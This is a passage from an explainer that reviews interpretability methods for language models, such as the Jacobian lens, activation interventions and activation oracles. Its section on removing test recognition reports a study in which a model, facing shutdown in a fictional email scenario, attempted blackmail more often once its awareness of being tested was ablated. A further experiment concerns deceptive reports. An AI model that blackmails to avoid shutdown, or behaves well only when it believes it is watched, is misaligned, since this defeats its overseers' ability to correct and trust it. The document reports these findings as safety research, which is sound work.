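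The order reverses if the aim is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens predicts it best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. But a good prediction doesn't always show that a lens has read something from the activation. In early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. When Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts.

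### An arithmetic example

The clearest demonstration of the Jacobian lens uses Claude Opus 4.5 and the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The model correctly answers 49 without writing out any steps. Working it out by hand gives 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues tracked how these three numbers ranked in the readout at the final token position.

None of the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appears in the list in roughly the first third of the layers. They then rise in the ranking together until around layer 71, where 21 reaches first place. About eight layers later 42 replaces it, and 49, the only one of the three that appears in the output, reaches first place only in the final layers.

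The order of 21, 42 and 49 is the main evidence here. If the lens were only predicting the answer from the prompt, as the tuned lens tends to do, 49 should appear early and stay on top. There is also no obvious reason why a list of numbers loosely related to the prompt would put 21 first and 42 second. The fact that all three numbers climb is less informative, since number tokens in general could move up the list when the model is doing arithmetic.

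The depths are also less precise than they look. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so eight layers on their scale covers only two samples. Nanda was persuaded by the result but notes that the sampling makes it hard to tell how sharply the stages are separated. In interventions that didn't use the lens, 21, 42 and 49 affected the answer at the same depths as in the lens readings.

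The readout shows the intermediate values but not how the model computed them. If it shows 21 and then 42, we can infer that the model doubled the number, but we can't tell from the readout which attention heads or neurons did it, or whether the model multiplied by two or retrieved a memorised fact.

### Reading a grid of layers and positions

In a grid of top-ranked tokens, each column shows how the readout at one position changes across layers, and each row shows how the readout at one layer changes across positions in the text.

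For example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The tokenizer splits "crookedly" into several tokens, one of which is "ook". From bottom to top, the column at "ook" contains "arithmetic" and "math", which describe the task, then "nine", the intermediate result, then "seven", the answer, and finally "edly", the next token of the word the model is copying. So a single column can contain both the steps of a calculation the model doesn't write down and the next token of an unrelated sentence.

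In Sonnet 4.5, the grid has three bands:

- Up to about layer 38, most of the words are noise.
- From about layer 38 to layer 92, many cells contain concepts related to the task. The same word often stays on top for several neighbouring positions, which rarely happens in the other bands.
- Above about layer 92, the cells show the token the model is about to write.

A word in the top band therefore shows little more than the output probabilities do. Intermediate results appear mostly in the middle band, though next-token predictions sometimes appear there too. Cells also contain words that are close to the right one but wrong. When the model was silently counting the characters in a 40-character line, the readout included "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty".

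The bands are also visible in small open models, at somewhat different depths. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on Hugging Face, applies the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the middle layers show possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top concept from layer 22 to layer 24, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. Both grids show the same forward pass, but someone using only the logit lens would conclude that the spider concept appears about five layers later than it does.

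Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether noise in the first third of the layers means that these layers contain nothing words could express, or that the lens can't read what they contain. One of their experiments suggests the model does change at around layer 38. They replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and measured, without using the lens, how close the resulting activation was to each country's usual one. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as they changed the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's activation and then switched abruptly to the other's. This makes the boundary more credible, but it doesn't rule out readable content in earlier layers.

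### What an averaged Jacobian measures

There is also mathematical evidence that the lens itself gets worse in early layers. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, an analysis from August, treat the average final vector over present and later positions as a function $f$ of the activation $h$. If $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then a result called Stein's lemma gives

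$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares straight-line fit. In practice, there are two sources of error. The remaining layers aren't linear, so any straight line misses some of what they do, and the activations aren't Gaussian, so the averaged Jacobian isn't quite the best fit. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output. The lens has to approximate more processing when it reads an early layer, so we should expect more noise there even if the activations are meaningful.

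A Jacobian can still avoid the skipping ahead of a fitted map, because the theorem that makes the two equal relies on assumptions that may not hold in a transformer. It assumes that activations are Gaussian, but the toy feature above is 0 at 99% of positions and 1 at the rest, which is far from a bell curve. Many real features are thought to be absent at most positions too. The theorem also treats the final vectors as depending on a single activation, whereas in a transformer they depend on other positions as well. A regression on $h$ picks up anything those positions contribute that happens to vary with $h$, while a Jacobian holds them fixed, so the two can differ even when every activation is Gaussian.

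Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, published in October, also reject the Gaussian assumption, because activations contain extreme outliers. They add that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. In their account, the lens selects directions with a particular kind of effect. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of its averaged effect is a product of three factors:

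$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a nudge along $v$ has on the final layer. The other two factors, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how consistent that effect is across later positions ($\rho_\tau(v)$) and across contexts ($\rho_c(v)$). A direction with an average effect of 10 and consistencies of 0.2 has a product of 0.4. A direction with an average effect of 1 and consistencies of 0.9 has a product of 0.81, so the lens favours it even though its average effect is ten times smaller.

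This helps explain why the lens is good at finding topics and entities, which tend to matter in similar ways for many tokens. It also suggests that the lens will miss information that changes with every word, such as the part of speech, and concepts whose effect depends on the surrounding text, because both partly cancel in the average. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process everything differently. They confirmed the predicted order of directions in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. They also found that the lens's directions in four open models were more consistent than random ones, though they used only one dataset and one layer per model.

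None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for almost any share of the variance in the activations. This fits Anthropic's finding that the concepts active in the Jacobian lens at any one time accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Most of what is in the activations is therefore something else, though a full grid of words can make it look otherwise.

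Both analyses suggest changing what goes into the average. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs $(t, t')$ accounts for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a close neighbour, and others involve a few positions that influence, or respond to, many others. Keeping only the strongest fifth of pairs raised the average number of grid cells with a known intermediate in the top ten from 18.7 to 22.1. But results on two-step factual questions didn't improve, and the measure doesn't penalise irrelevant words. The formula that Ostrow and colleagues analyse leaves out a position's effect on itself, so it omits some of the pairs Yan and colleagues found strongest.

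*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) addresses the dependence on context more directly. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately within each, and combines the eight matrices using a weight for each. This makes the lens less of a compromise between unrelated contexts but adds parameters to choose.

### Single tokens, unordered words and unreadable cells

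Barez and colleagues note that all three lenses work mainly with single tokens. In one of Anthropic's examples, the concept is blackmail, but the readout contains the fragments "black" and "ext". "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a reader has to combine. A concept spread over many tokens may not be recognisable at all.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They averaged the activations at the end of those passages and extracted the direction that best distinguishes this average from the averages for other words. This lens does find "blackmail" and "photosynthesis". But like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the final answer in early layers, as we would expect from the argument about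 fitted maps. Some words also keep appearing where they seem irrelevant, and someone has to choose the word list in advance.

A model's vocabulary also affects which concepts a lens can show. Qwen's includes many Chinese tokens that each express a whole phrase in a few characters. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" in Qwen3.6 27B's readouts when the text was ambiguous. One case was the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", the first sign that the text is verse. "Song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. Nanda suspects that English-language models represent something similar, which a lens limited to single tokens can't show.

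The authors' second concern is that the readout is an unordered collection of words. A cell with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the spider has eight legs, or there are eight spiders and the legs belong to something else. If the model represents such relations, the lens discards them.

Some cells make no sense, even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these could be noise from the averaging, concepts with no single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. They haven't measured how often such cells occur. This makes it hard to interpret a grid with a few striking words among many that nobody can explain, since readers will naturally remember the striking ones.

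Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. That seems about right. A surprising word in a readout is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of a word is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

### Replications on open models

Nanda's group built their Jacobian lens for Qwen3.6 27B from 25 texts of 128 tokens each. They left out the first four tokens of each text because those tokens' vectors were unusually long. They also had to write new test prompts that suited the model's abilities, so their results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

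| Test | Result on Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Questions in other languages | Replicated |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
| Two-step factual questions | Weak |
| Rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda counts the associations as a success, because the test accepted only one answer per prompt, and considers the paper's core claims replicated. The boundaries between bands of layers were also less clean than in Claude. For the two failures, Nanda suggests experimenter error or a less capable model. Tokenization might also explain the arithmetic result. Many models, as Nanda mentions in another context, split numbers into single digits and so have no token for 21, 42 or 49. So far, the arithmetic readout has been shown only in Claude.

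A self-described beginner posted a much less favourable replication, using GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, on the forum LessWrong. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction across 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting it to more text didn't help. Leaving out the first tokens of each text improved its ranks in early layers up to twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer tested.

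This is weaker evidence against the Jacobian lens than it appears. Gurnee and colleagues also found that it was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, and they don't use it for that. The replication didn't test whether either lens could find a known intermediate result. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, as Belrose and colleagues had found, and such a small model may not work out many intermediate results in a single forward pass. It is harder to dismiss the replication's finding that the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, since averaging over later positions might have been expected to help.

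Both lenses give common tokens an advantage that doesn't depend on the activation. In the last step, they add the same fixed bias to the scores, and in the replication this bias had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency across the vocabulary. Subtracting the bias made both lenses' ranks much worse, although the logit lens's ranks were still better.

In another test, the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ and set the rest to zero. This version beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces. Commas and spaces are often the right next token, so a lens can score well by listing them regardless of what the activation contains.

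## Does the model use what a readout shows?

When a lens shows "Mars" or "21" partway through a forward pass, we learn that the activation contains information about Mars or 21. It takes more evidence to show that the model uses this information to produce its output, and still more to show that the model needs it.

A model can contain information it cannot use. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward part has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix turns their values into an update of 768 numbers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the update. These dimensions can still vary with the text, so a decoder trained on the neurons could detect a concept there almost perfectly, even though later layers receive nothing from those dimensions.

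A model can also use information without needing it. If two attention heads both move information about "Davis" to the final position, the model may use both and still answer correctly when either one is missing.

### Four kinds of intervention

Steering adds a multiple of some direction $v$ to the residual stream:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

If adding a "spider" direction makes the model write about spiders, the later layers respond to that direction. This doesn't show that the model uses it on ordinary prompts, where the direction may never be that strong.

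Ablation removes whatever the activation contains along $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

Ablation can support the claim that the model needs a concept to produce its answer. If ablating $v$ makes the answer worse than removing random directions does, the model needed something that the ablation removed. If nothing changes, the model may be able to produce the answer another way, or $v$ may have captured only part of the concept.

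Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of one component, such as an attention head. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", with the stored output in place of that component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", later layers use information about the landmark from that component. Patching can also be limited to one direction $v$ of length 1, by changing the activation $h_B$ of the second run so that its projection on $v$ matches that of the first run's $h_A$:

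$$h_B \leftarrow h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

The coordinate swap exchanges two concepts within a single run. Let $v_s$ be the vector for the concept to take out, such as "spider", and $v_t$ the vector for its replacement, such as "ant". With both vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, the swap is

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c = (c_s, c_t)$ contains the strengths of the two concepts, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. The pseudoinverse is necessary because vectors for similar concepts overlap. Suppose the two vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. An activation that consists only of the spider vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the ant vector, but the pseudoinverse correctly gives strengths of 1 and 0.

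Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler form:

$$h \leftarrow h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

So the swap changes almost nothing when both concepts are nearly absent, which matters for interpreting swaps that fail.

Successfully swapping one concept for another is good evidence that the model uses them, because the swap leads to a specific new answer. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying that a spider has 8 legs, but few would make it say 6. A swap doesn't show that the model needed either concept to answer.

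### Replacing a step the model doesn't write

The Jacobian lens provides a vector for every token in the vocabulary, so researchers can use it for these interventions as well as readouts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The readout contained "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

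The swaps also worked on less factual intermediates. One prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to repeat or switch, replying with one letter. At the final full stop, the readout contained words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and exchanging the "repeat" and "switch" directions flipped the reply in both cases. Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, found this particularly convincing because a model that was only predicting the next token would have no obvious reason to represent a plan at a full stop.

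Gurnee and colleagues tested this more broadly on 50 two-hop prompts, whose answers depend on an unwritten intermediate fact. They replaced each intermediate with a random alternative from the same category and counted a swap as successful only if the answer matching the alternative became the model's first choice. The swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

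These successes could have another explanation. Suppose a question asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus a direction for capital cities. The model could then reach "Paris" by combining a general association with France and the idea of a capital, without first working out the country. Swapping the "France" direction would still change the answer, because it would change part of the "Paris" direction.

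To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate or the answer over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate's vector worked only because it contained some of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Instead, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. Nanda accepts this as evidence against that explanation for Claude. But in the replication on Qwen3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris. The Qwen results therefore don't show that the model takes two steps.

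In the arithmetic example, Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order of 21, 42 and 49 with interventions that didn't use the lens's vectors. They averaged the activations over many prompts where the first intermediate result had some other value, subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This changed the answer at around layer 71 and had no effect earlier or later. The corresponding change to 42 worked at around layer 79, and the change to 49 worked only in the last few layers. So the model uses each number within a narrow range of layers.

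Swaps were less reliable when Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one vector can serve many different questions. They used the same swap of "France" for "China" on questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and did the same with months, animals and number words. At normal strength, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, including 42 of 48 for countries and none of 48 for number words. Doubling the strength raised the total to 101. Animal swaps rarely worked, so the spider example is more favourable than the typical result for animals.

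In most failed swaps, the model still gave its original answer. The failures were concentrated where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly. The simpler form of the swap formula predicts this, because a small $c_s$ leaves little to exchange. The failures therefore don't show that the model ignores the concept. It may represent small numbers along directions that don't match the vectors for number words, or it may process them somewhere the lens can't read.

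### Most of the effect from a small share of the variance

The lens accounts for only a small part of the activations, so the same concept might have just as much influence through the rest. To check, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate without using the lens. For "China", they averaged the activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates.

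They approximated the resulting vector by a sum of 25 lens vectors with non-negative weights. This sum, the part inside the lens's directions, typically accounted for 10–15% of the vector's variance. The remainder was the part outside. They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts:

| What was swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
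| Part inside the lens's directions | 61% |
| Part outside | 28% |
| Part outside, with re-entry blocked | 6% |

Later layers can respond to a change in the part outside the lens's directions by writing the new country into those directions. To block this re-entry, Gurnee and colleagues held the intermediate's strengths along those directions at their values from an undisturbed run. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that most of the outside part's effect depended on re-entry. But the block also keeps the original country active, and it competes with the new one, so the 6% may understate what the outside part could do without that competition.

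Another experiment gave a similar result when the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swaps along the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part, although the inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues scaled all the changes to the same size, so the inside part's greater effect wasn't due to a larger change.

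Some of this advantage is built in, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on later outputs. It is less obvious why these directions would also control intermediate results that the model never writes. One likely reason is that later layers amplify them. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block responds about ten times as strongly to a lens vector as to a random direction of the same length. A PCA plot could easily omit these directions.

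### Visible but unused, and used but invisible

A word can appear in the readout during a task that doesn't depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish that never mentioned the language by name, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question. They set four kinds of task:

| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
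| Answer a question that depends on the language | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo; "Hola" becomes "Bonjour" |
| Continue the passage | Still continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Still detects an inserted French sentence |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks. The swap changed the answers in the first two tasks on nearly every trial but had little effect on the other two. The readout alone could not distinguish these tasks. The swap covered only the question, so the model could still have used "Spanish" at other positions when continuing the passage. The result shows that continuing the passage, unlike naming the language, didn't depend on the word at the swapped positions.

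A model can also use information that a readout doesn't show. To keep lines roughly equal in length, a model has to track how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked for the length of a line, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked only for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote a number.

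Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the numbers from 40 to 49 for those from 60 to 69. The model changed the stated length to 65 and the first letter to "S", but broke lines in the same places. The results were similar across eleven passages. The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence, because a swap does little when the numbers are barely present. The model also broke lines correctly while its readout contained no numbers, which is stronger evidence. It must have had information about length in some form the lens doesn't show.

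In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe the same information moving from an automatic to an accessible form when the task requires it. They compare this with human perception, where a visual illusion can change what people report seeing without necessarily changing how they move.

### What the model can do without

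To test more broadly whether the model needs the lens directions, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active ones at every token position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not simply block its output. At the strongest setting, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell to near zero. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions were almost unaffected, but Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translation and writing sonnets. On school-level maths problems, removing the directions did less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

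Whether a model needs a concept can also depend on the layer and the task. In one set of 63 prompts, each prompt implied a concept without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. When "France" was removed from layers 38–54, the model could still name the country, but it became about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different one. The early representation seems to help the model keep the word out of its answer, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from seeing "France" in the grid.

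### Removing the recognition of a test

The ablation most relevant to AI safety used a fictional blackmail scenario. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns from a company's messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The readout included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and "leverage" and "threat" later. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether the model behaved well because it recognised the scenario as a test.

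Researchers chose 28 tokens related to testing and fiction, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", and removed their directions at every position in the middle layers. They ran six versions of a blackmail scenario 30 times each, with and without this change. Removing the directions reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most runs with the directions removed, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

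Nanda is cautious about this result because removing these directions also makes it harder for the model to write words like "scenario". The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and once it has written that the situation is a test, that text affects everything that follows. The ablation might therefore work by blocking certain words in the reasoning, without removing the model's recognition that it is being tested. Banning those words from the output could also have reduced the 71%.

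Nanda still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 unaltered runs where it didn't mention a test. At the 7% rate of the altered runs, we would expect about four attempts. A comparison that banned the words but left the activations alone would help separate the two explanations.

Another ablation had a better control. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when asked, then tested it without asking for any. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. So the removal mostly undid the effect of the training, rather than making reports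 less honest in general. A second test, with hidden instructions to deceive, was less clear, because the removal undid only part of the improvement and also made the untrained model more deceptive.

### Unnatural activations and backup routes

Every intervention risks creating an activation the model would never produce on its own. Later layers may then respond in ways that reveal little about ordinary processing. Stronger interventions increase this risk, so swaps that succeed only at double strength are weaker evidence than those that succeed at normal strength.

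Nanda argues that errors in the lens matter more for interventions than for readouts. Removing an imprecise vector takes out only a fraction of the concept. Steering against the vector can compensate, but it also pushes the activation along the vector's error. Nanda's group encountered this problem with the Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" that it had found in Qwen. Removing the tokens' directions had little effect, but steering strongly against them made the model miss jokes. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explained the pun, but under steering it praised the egg's nutritional value. The group used the strongest steering that still left the text coherent, and Nanda notes that it is hard to rule out that the steering was just breaking the model.

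Ablation can also miss something the model does use, because other components may compensate. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which later components that were normally inactive took over when an earlier one was removed. Suppose head A adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and head B adds 2 only when A's contribution is missing. Ablating A leaves the score unchanged, which shows that the model doesn't need A, even though it normally uses it.

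### The dispute over patching a single direction

Patching one direction can give the opposite kind of error, a strong effect from a direction that plays no part in the normal computation. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values, and returns $x$ again:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output does not depend on $h_1$. $h_2$ is always 0, though a nonzero value would affect the output. The input affects the output only through $h_3$.

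Suppose we patch from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. We can also patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve $h_3$. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$, so their projections on $v$ differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, and the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$. The hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1$, which is also 5. The patch has used the difference in $h_1$, which the output doesn't depend on, to switch on $h_2$, which is normally inactive.

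Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to avoid, that heads in later layers use this signal, and that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to look for a direction in that feed-forward part that would change the answer when patched.

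Each patch's score is the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What was patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward part | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction within it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
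| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole feed-forward part slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching a single direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. Someone who tried only the single direction might conclude that this part of the model carries the signal. In the residual stream, patching a single direction and patching the whole activation had similar effects, and Makelov and colleagues argue that patches there are less prone to this illusion.

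In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion". They attribute the effect to the network's geometry, arguing that activations naturally vary along directions the next matrix ignores, so a direction that faithfully represents a concept can include some of that variation.

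They also applied the illusion test to $h_3$ in the small network. The test removes the ignored part of a direction and patches along the rest. The output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the one direction that both sides consider correct failed the test. It failed only because the remaining vector was left shorter than length 1. If we rescale the vector to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ then also gives 5, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which looks better than the correct direction's 1.8. The test therefore can't identify the misleading direction in this network, with or without rescaling. This is because the network has only one output, so removing the ignored part always leaves the same direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the matrix has 768 outputs.

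The two groups also disagree about what counts as a success. Wu and colleagues point out that the feed-forward patch flipped at most 4.2% of answers, compared with around 85% in their own work on another model. They regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so a component matters if patching it removes nearly half the preference, even if that rarely flips the answer by itself.

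A direction chosen because patching it changes the output may not be one the model normally uses. The swaps with the Jacobian lens are less prone to this problem because they act on the residual stream, and the lens vectors come from averages over unrelated text, not from a search for directions that would change these particular answers.

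## Can a second model describe an activation in sentences?

A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three words are related, but a sentence could. Several groups have therefore trained one language model to take in another model's activation and describe it in sentences. The description may be made up, though, and there is no known correct answer to check it against.

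### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, need no training. A researcher copies an activation out of one forward pass and inserts it into another, at a placeholder in a prompt that asks for an explanation. The model then continues the text as if the placeholder were an ordinary word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that off-the-shelf models can do this to some extent, but that training works substantially better.

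LatentQA, also from 2024, provided a way to train them. It uses conversations in which an instruction reveals what the assistant will do, such as a request to construct a logical paradox in the next reply. A second model receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extended this to about a million training examples by adding classification tasks and practice at predicting the text around an activation. The resulting activation oracles can sometimes recover information that isn't in the text. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and an oracle could extract the word from that model's activations.

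Later tests were less encouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the public oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and made up details confidently when pushed to be specific. Many of their apparent successes had a simpler explanation, text inversion, in which an oracle works out roughly what the passage was about and answers from that. Oracles can do this because most of their training consists of predicting nearby text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate.

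An oracle can also guess an answer from the question alone. If a researcher asks whether the model has inferred that the user speaks Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer whatever the activation contains.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, removed the question. Their natural language autoencoder, published in May 2026, consists of two models, both made from the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. For a single activation, training works as follows:

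1. The model under study processes a text, and software copies the residual stream at one token position after layer $\ell$, usually about two thirds of the way up. It scales this vector to length 1. Call the result $h$.
2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the model, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with a scaled version of $h$ in place of one token's embedding. It writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages.
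3. The reconstructor, a copy of only the first $\ell$ layers, reads $z$. A learned linear map and offset turn its activation at the last token into a guess, $\hat h$.
4. The squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$ is the error, and training updates both models to reduce it.

Averaged over many activations, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

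where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor never sees $h$ or the original text, so everything it knows about them comes from the description. It learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because its output is a random sample of words and the error has no slope with respect to a word. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

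Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average scores 0.

The loss does not require readable text. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features a model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this initial training, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance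 in the activations. The first descriptions therefore imitate Claude's guesses, which are based on the text alone and not on the activation.

Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the initial style, then raised the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If the average activation is close to zero and both the activation and its reconstruction have length 1, an FVE of 0.7 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.85, or an angle of about 32 degrees. That is close for a space with thousands of dimensions, but many details could still be lost.

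Sviatoslav Chalnev had independently developed a closely related method and published early results in March 2026, in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. Chalnev concluded that the descriptions were often plausible but lost a lot of information, and were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

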